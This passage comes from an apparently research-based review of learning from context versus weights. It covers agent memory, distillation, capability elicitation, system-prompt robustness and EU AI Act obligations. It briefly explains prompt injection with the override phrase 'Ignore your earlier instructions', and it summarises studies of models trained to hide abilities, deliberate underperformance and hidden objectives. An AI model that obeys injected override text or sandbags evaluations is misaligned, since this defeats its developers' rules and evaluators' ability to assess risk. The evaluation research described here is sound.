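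The same caution was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether a model could learn new facts without losing unchanged ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, cautious fine-tuning lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO was the only weight-update method that avoided this trade-off, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were very noisy.

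The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. But GEPA had only one prompt, which it rewrote at each stage without any of the old examples to test it on. A developer who saved a separate prompt for each subject would still have had the financial one. The loss therefore came from rewriting the prompt, and is weaker evidence against keeping experience in the context in general. On tasks with three linked steps in an email program, a growing playbook of advice raised the success rate of an agent using a larger Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%.

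*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model with changing its harness, the code that controls what enters the model's context, how it uses tools and when it stops. The better method depended on the subject. A harness does more than an encoder because it also processes the model's outputs, but changing it doesn't change the weights.

For questions that required searching Wikipedia, changing the harness worked as well as training the model and needed only about 6% as many attempts by the model. The new harness raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, mainly by processing the model's search queries and controlling which documents came back.

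In math, changing only the harness reached a best score of 0.4%, compared with 15.4% for training. The small model wrote such long solutions that 96% of them hit the length limit. New instructions and limits on its responses didn't fix this, but training reduced the share to 31%. Once the model had been trained a little, changing the harness began to help too, and alternating between the two methods reached 24.8%. Kim and colleagues report each method's best test score during its run, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

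Alternating also did best in the other two subjects, searching and chess puzzles. It beat a version that could change only the prompts by 4 to 13 points, which means that much of the harness's contribution came from changes other than wording. In *JoMoHa* (2026), which also trains the model that writes the harness, joint training reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training the weights alone and 80.5% for changing the harness alone.

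The best method in these experiments seems to depend on what the model lacked. Context was best when the model needed to know how an environment worked, and a new harness was best when it needed better access to documents. Training was best when the model had a bad habit, such as giving in to pressure or writing too much. This fits the results on fixed data, where context was better for new facts and training was better for new patterns. However, the studies used different forms of context and different amounts of training, and all the models were small by current standards. A stronger model may be better at using its notes to change a habit.

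### Running costs and forgetting

Records in the context add computation every time the model runs. If an agent has produced 5,000 tokens on its current task, adding 76,000 tokens of old records makes each new token attend to about 16 times as many positions. A provider can store the keys and values for these records so the model doesn't reprocess them at every step. But when a program deletes the oldest record to make room, the model has to reprocess the remaining ones, because their keys and values depended on it. If the records make the agent's attempts shorter, that offsets part of the added computation.

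Training takes more compute at the start than adding records to the input, but less on each later call. Fallah and colleagues used two GPUs, one to run the model and one to train it at the same time. If training takes T units of compute and the records would add c units to every call, training uses less compute overall after T/c calls, provided that the trained model does as well without the records. But an agent that keeps learning has to be trained repeatedly, and a provider has to store separate weights for each user or environment. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal compute, so their results don't show which method uses less.

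An agent can lose what it has learned with either method. Training on a new task can overwrite weights that an earlier task needs, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When the agent relies on context instead, a program may delete an old record to make room, or new records may change how the model uses old ones. In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, scores on earlier scenarios fell from their best level by an average of 8.9 points with context and 4.2 with self-distillation, so freezing the weights did not prevent forgetting.

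Experience from one environment can also reduce success in another. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved records between environments, success improved on the code problems but fell in the apps. A developer can fix this by deleting the harmful records and keeping the rest. Removing a LoRA module is just as easy, but it discards everything the module has learned.

They also removed the records from agents that had used both methods. On code problems it had already seen, one agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both its new weights and its records, 32.1% with only the weights and 23.6% with only the records. The weights had therefore absorbed some of the experience, even though nobody had trained them to replace the records.

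### Moving experience from context into weights

Some systems deliberately transfer information from an agent's context into its weights, so that the agent can learn quickly from the context and later free the space. They build on context distillation, which is difficult to repeat for one text after another.

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have the model select where to store new information. For each passage, Qwen2.5-7B selects up to ten of its 28 layers, and a program trains LoRA modules in those layers on statements that follow from the passage. To improve these selections, the researchers had the model generate ten for each passage, tested each one, and rewarded those that helped it learn the new passage without forgetting the old ones.

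They then fed the model 100 passages in a row and asked questions about each without showing the text again.

| Method | Right after each passage | After all 100 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no passages | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Chosen layers, no reward for remembering | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Chosen layers, full reward | 35.4% | 20.5% |

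The full method forgot far less than ordinary fine-tuning, but after 100 passages it answered fewer questions correctly than the original model did without any of the passages. Always training the last ten layers retained 20.1%, so the model's own choices made little difference to retention.

Wang and colleagues got better results when the model had to absorb one long document in pieces. On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, it scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in its context. On documents of up to 64,000 tokens, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%. But the test used only 40 of the shorter documents and 20 of the longer ones, with one question each, so each difference amounts to less than two questions.

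Zhang, He and colleagues had much more success with single facts in *Cortex* (October 2026). Their system has the model write questions that a text might help answer, then answer them with the text in its context. It then trains the model to give the same answers without the text and to match its earlier internal vectors at every layer. The original weights stay frozen. The version with the best recall adds one hidden unit to each layer's feed-forward step for every new fact. The system also saves old questions and trains the model on them again during later updates, which helps prevent forgetting.

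Zhang and colleagues measure the share of the context's benefit that survives:

(score after training − original score) / (score with the context − original score).

If a text raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, and the trained model scores 70% without the text, the trained model has kept 50/60, or 83%, of the benefit. After 50 successive factual changes, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights kept 88.9% of the benefit and 99.8% of its performance on other questions. The best of the older editing methods tested kept 28.5% of the benefit. But each fact took at most 141 tokens to state, so all 50 would have fitted easily into an ordinary context. The method would save much more context space with thousands of facts, but this experiment did not test that many.

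Larger amounts of material were harder to store. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to use new programming packages from their documentation. It kept more than 90% of the benefit when it learned one package at a time, but only 45% to 59% when it learned 15 together.

The results for agents' experience were mixed. A Qwen model did better at household tasks in a text-based game after learning from summaries of earlier games than it had with the summaries in its context. On customer-service tasks, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 60.3% of the time without a summary and 64.7% with one. After training, it succeeded 62.0% of the time with one version of *Cortex* and 56.3% with the other. On the household game, both versions gave it about the full benefit of the summary, but one of them reduced its performance on general knowledge and math tests to 23% of the original level.

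## What prompting can show about a model's abilities and how far it can govern behaviour

Before a developer releases a model, evaluators test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Even if the model fails on all 100 prompts they try, it may have the ability and only need a different input. Vasudeva and colleagues' network, for example, scored close to zero on bare lists of facts that it had already learned.

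### What failed prompts leave open

If a prompt works and doesn't contain the solution, the model has the ability. Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. If 3% of the prompts in a large collection worked, 100 random picks from it would all fail slightly less than 5% of the time. After 100 failures, evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the collection works. But they can't rule out that one prompt in a thousand works, or that a kind of prompt they never thought of would, and one working prompt is enough for someone who wants to misuse the model.

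Failure to find a prompt that elicits an ability is more informative when the search is stronger. Nordby proposes training soft prompts, because gradient descent can use the model's internal workings to find an input that a person would miss. But training can miss soft prompts too. In one of Hsu and Lai's experiments, it failed to find one that could be calculated with a formula. Nordby therefore goes too far in claiming that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts.

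Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on examples of the task. If it then succeeds, either it already had the ability or the training taught it something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that test scores don't clearly separate these cases, since scores before training can be the same in both and can rise with more data in both. The difference matters because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one usually takes more of both.

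### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model has to learn from the examples before it succeeds. Let ℓᵢ be −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the i-th correct answer just before training on it, and let L be the final model's average loss on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL.

The sum counts the bits needed to state all the answers to a model that learns as it goes. Subtracting nL removes what the model still can't predict at the end. The remainder is the information the model absorbed and can use on new questions. If the answers are random, the EDL is about zero, however well the model memorizes them.

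Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of two bits per question, and both reach half a bit after 100 training examples. The first makes its whole improvement after one example, so its EDL is 1.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is 75 bits. The two models have the same scores as each other before and after training, but the first probably already knew how to answer and only had to learn what the evaluators wanted.

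*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and to tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only one example. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

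Evaluators can also limit how much of the model they train. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 94 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. That is too little information to contain much of a skill, so most of what the tuned model does must come from its original weights.

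Training only a few weights is not enough to show that a model already had an ability, though. Genewein and colleagues gave an untrained transformer a new skill by training a soft prompt with very few numbers. The training used a great deal of data, so evaluators have to count the data as well as the trained weights.

Fast early gains can also be misleading. A model may give the right answer but fail because it writes "The answer is 12" where the test expects "12". A few examples teach it the expected format, and the score rises sharply, but this gain isn't evidence about the harder part of the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. They warn that EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should use the same one.

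Evaluators can also give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability, such as an early saved version or one whose training data left out the subject. If it improves as quickly as the model being tested, the examples are probably teaching the skill. Another check is to test for knowledge missing from the fine-tuning data, as Vasudeva and colleagues did with the subjects they left out.

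For some safety decisions, whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it matters less than how much data and training are needed. If a hundred examples and an hour of training give a model a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get that ability.

### What evaluators are asked to do

The most detailed official guidance is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to it. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize the risk of underestimating a model's abilities. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect it to be used. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous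 Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code's appendix on elicitation and compares the practice of eight developers.

The code lists fine-tuning as one example of such methods, along with prompt engineering, tools and more computation per answer. It doesn't seem to require fine-tuning in every test, but the matching rule implies when evaluators need it. If a developer publishes a model's weights or sells a service for fine-tuning it, people who might misuse the model can train it, so a test based only on prompts leaves out a method available to them. If users can only type into a chat window, tests with prompts and tools come closer to showing what they could achieve, at least while nobody steals the weights.

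Developers can satisfy parts of this guidance without any training. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic varied the computation available to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Some of the CBRN tests counted a success if any of five attempts worked. Allowing five attempts reduces the chance of missing an ability that appears only occasionally, but all five may fail if the prompt is unsuitable.

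In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise asks evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, and mentions methods ranging from careful prompts to external tools. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes state-of-the-art elicitation in a safety framework based partly on the EU code. A model might also underperform deliberately. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning was the most effective way to reveal abilities they had trained models to hide.

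### Rules in the prompt and habits in the weights

Developers also have to choose between input and weights when they want a model to behave in a certain way. They can write rules into a system prompt, but the model receives these rules in the same sequence of vectors as the user's messages and any retrieved documents, and attention can draw on all of them. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in a standard transformer forces the model to give the developer's part priority, so it has to learn this in training. A web page that contains "Ignore your earlier instructions" can therefore lead the model to disregard the developer's rules, a problem called prompt injection.

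*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) shows how much a model's weights affect how well it follows instructions. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model already trained to follow instructions, averaged 52.2 out of 100 on four sets of tests. Further supervised fine-tuning raised its average to 68.3 and its score on the hardest set from 24.4 to 57.9. A larger Llama model averaged 78.7 with the same kind of training and 83.2 with DPO added. Fallah and colleagues' self-distillation likewise made Qwen3-8B far better at following rules already in its context.

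A trained habit is present every time the model runs, but training can produce habits that nobody intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) uses an automated search to find inputs that trigger such behavior, then repeats the search with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The prompts made the failures much less frequent but did not eliminate them, so they partly compensated for a fault in the weights. They may help the model choose the right response because they describe the intended behavior in detail.

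Moving a disposition from the prompt into the weights can also fail. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports a negative result from training small models in behavior that developers usually get from system prompts. A first evaluation of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, trained on 1,085 examples, suggested a gain of 15.3 points on a programming test. But the same procedure lowered the score of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights by 15.8 points, because the training data led it to shorten its reasoning. Larger models may do better, as they did when researchers distilled conversations with a helpful assistant in 2021.

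Instructions given during training can change what a model learns. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would then also admit to hidden objectives. The honesty carried over less when a system prompt during training told the models to admit errors, probably because the prompt already produced the behavior and training had less to change in the weights. But a prompt that described a thoroughly honest character made it carry over more. The researchers conclude that developers would probably have to tune such prompts case by case.

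The experiments suggest using both prompting and training. A developer can change an instruction in minutes, and anyone can read it. But if a rule has to hold when users try to break it, the developer also needs to train the model to follow it, and then check that the training didn't change anything else.

### Behavior that a prompt cannot specify

There is also a theoretical argument that fine-tuning can produce some behavior that no prompt can. A language model gives a probability π(x) to every text x. A prompt fixes some of the tokens, usually the first ones, and the model fills in the rest. A prompt can therefore restrict the model to texts that begin with certain words, but not to texts with no violence anywhere in them, because both peaceful and violent texts can begin in any way.

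Fine-tuning can reward or penalize a property of the whole text. With a reward r(x) and a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of training is

π′(x) ∝ π(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a model writes one of three stories with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the third is violent. If the reward is −5β for the violent story and zero for the others, its probability falls to about 0.17%. The other two rise to 62.4% and 37.4%, so the first is still five thirds as likely as the second.

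The same method can imitate any prompt, by strongly rewarding texts that contain the prompt's tokens in the right places. It can't make the model produce texts that had zero probability under the original model. In practice, it also fails when the model's texts almost never receive the reward. For example, training could hardly get a model to begin its texts with the factors of a very large number, because the model would have to produce the factors by chance before it could be rewarded for them.

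One reply is that a prompt can describe a property without specifying it token by token. "The following story contains no violence" should make violence rare if the model has learned to respect such descriptions. The methods would then differ only in degree. Lester and colleagues' soft prompts also matched fine-tuning on a set of benchmarks. Defenders of the argument answer that soft prompts are not tokens from the vocabulary, and that training them is closer to fine-tuning than to writing a prompt.

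The reply seems mostly right for ordinary language models. Fine-tuning with a finite penalty doesn't bring the probability of violence to zero either, so the practical question is which method makes violence rarer. But fine-tuning can sometimes teach a model something that no prompt can. For example, it could teach Genewein and colleagues' mixture of two coins, which no sequence of flips could. With a language model, however, we can say in a sentence that there are two possible coins, which a string of flips can't describe.

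The argument also gives a reason for caution about fine-tuning. If developers reward cheerful text, the model might learn to write as if people were kinder than they are, or as if censors had removed everything gloomy. Either way of writing would earn the reward in training, but the two could lead to very different answers about politics. A written instruction can also be ambiguous, but its author can reread it and make it more precise.

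### Using a model and modifying it under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. A company that adapts someone else's model therefore needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

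The Commission counts fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model, and its section on modification doesn't mention prompting. For most models, it defines training computation as computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which prompting doesn't do. For models with systemic risk, the definition is broader and generally covers all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It might therefore be unclear whether a company must count the computation it uses to run a compute-intensive prompt search on such a model, or to train a soft prompt for it.

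Most fine-tuning also falls far below the threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so if the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to fine-tune all the model's weights on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it.

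*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies apply these rules. One firm sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own name, with custom prompts and a system that retrieves its customers' documents. It concluded that it was not a model provider because these changes did not significantly alter the model's risk. Endal and colleagues object that the threshold may miss modifications that need little computation but have large effects. The experiments in which training a hundred weights closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning support this concern. However, the threshold is only an indicator, and the Commission could still find such a change significant.

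In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a computation threshold with an assessment of new or increased risks. They treat prompting an unmodified model as the lowest level of customization and fine-tuning as a much deeper one, but they regard every output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customized the model.

The legal test is different for complete AI systems, which include the model and the software around it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, explains that a company may become the provider of a system if it changes the system or its area of use in a way that makes the system high-risk. A company that used a new system prompt to turn a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties without changing any weights.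 Under the EU code, a signatory's description of its model should include the system prompts for all of its own systems that use the model, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.
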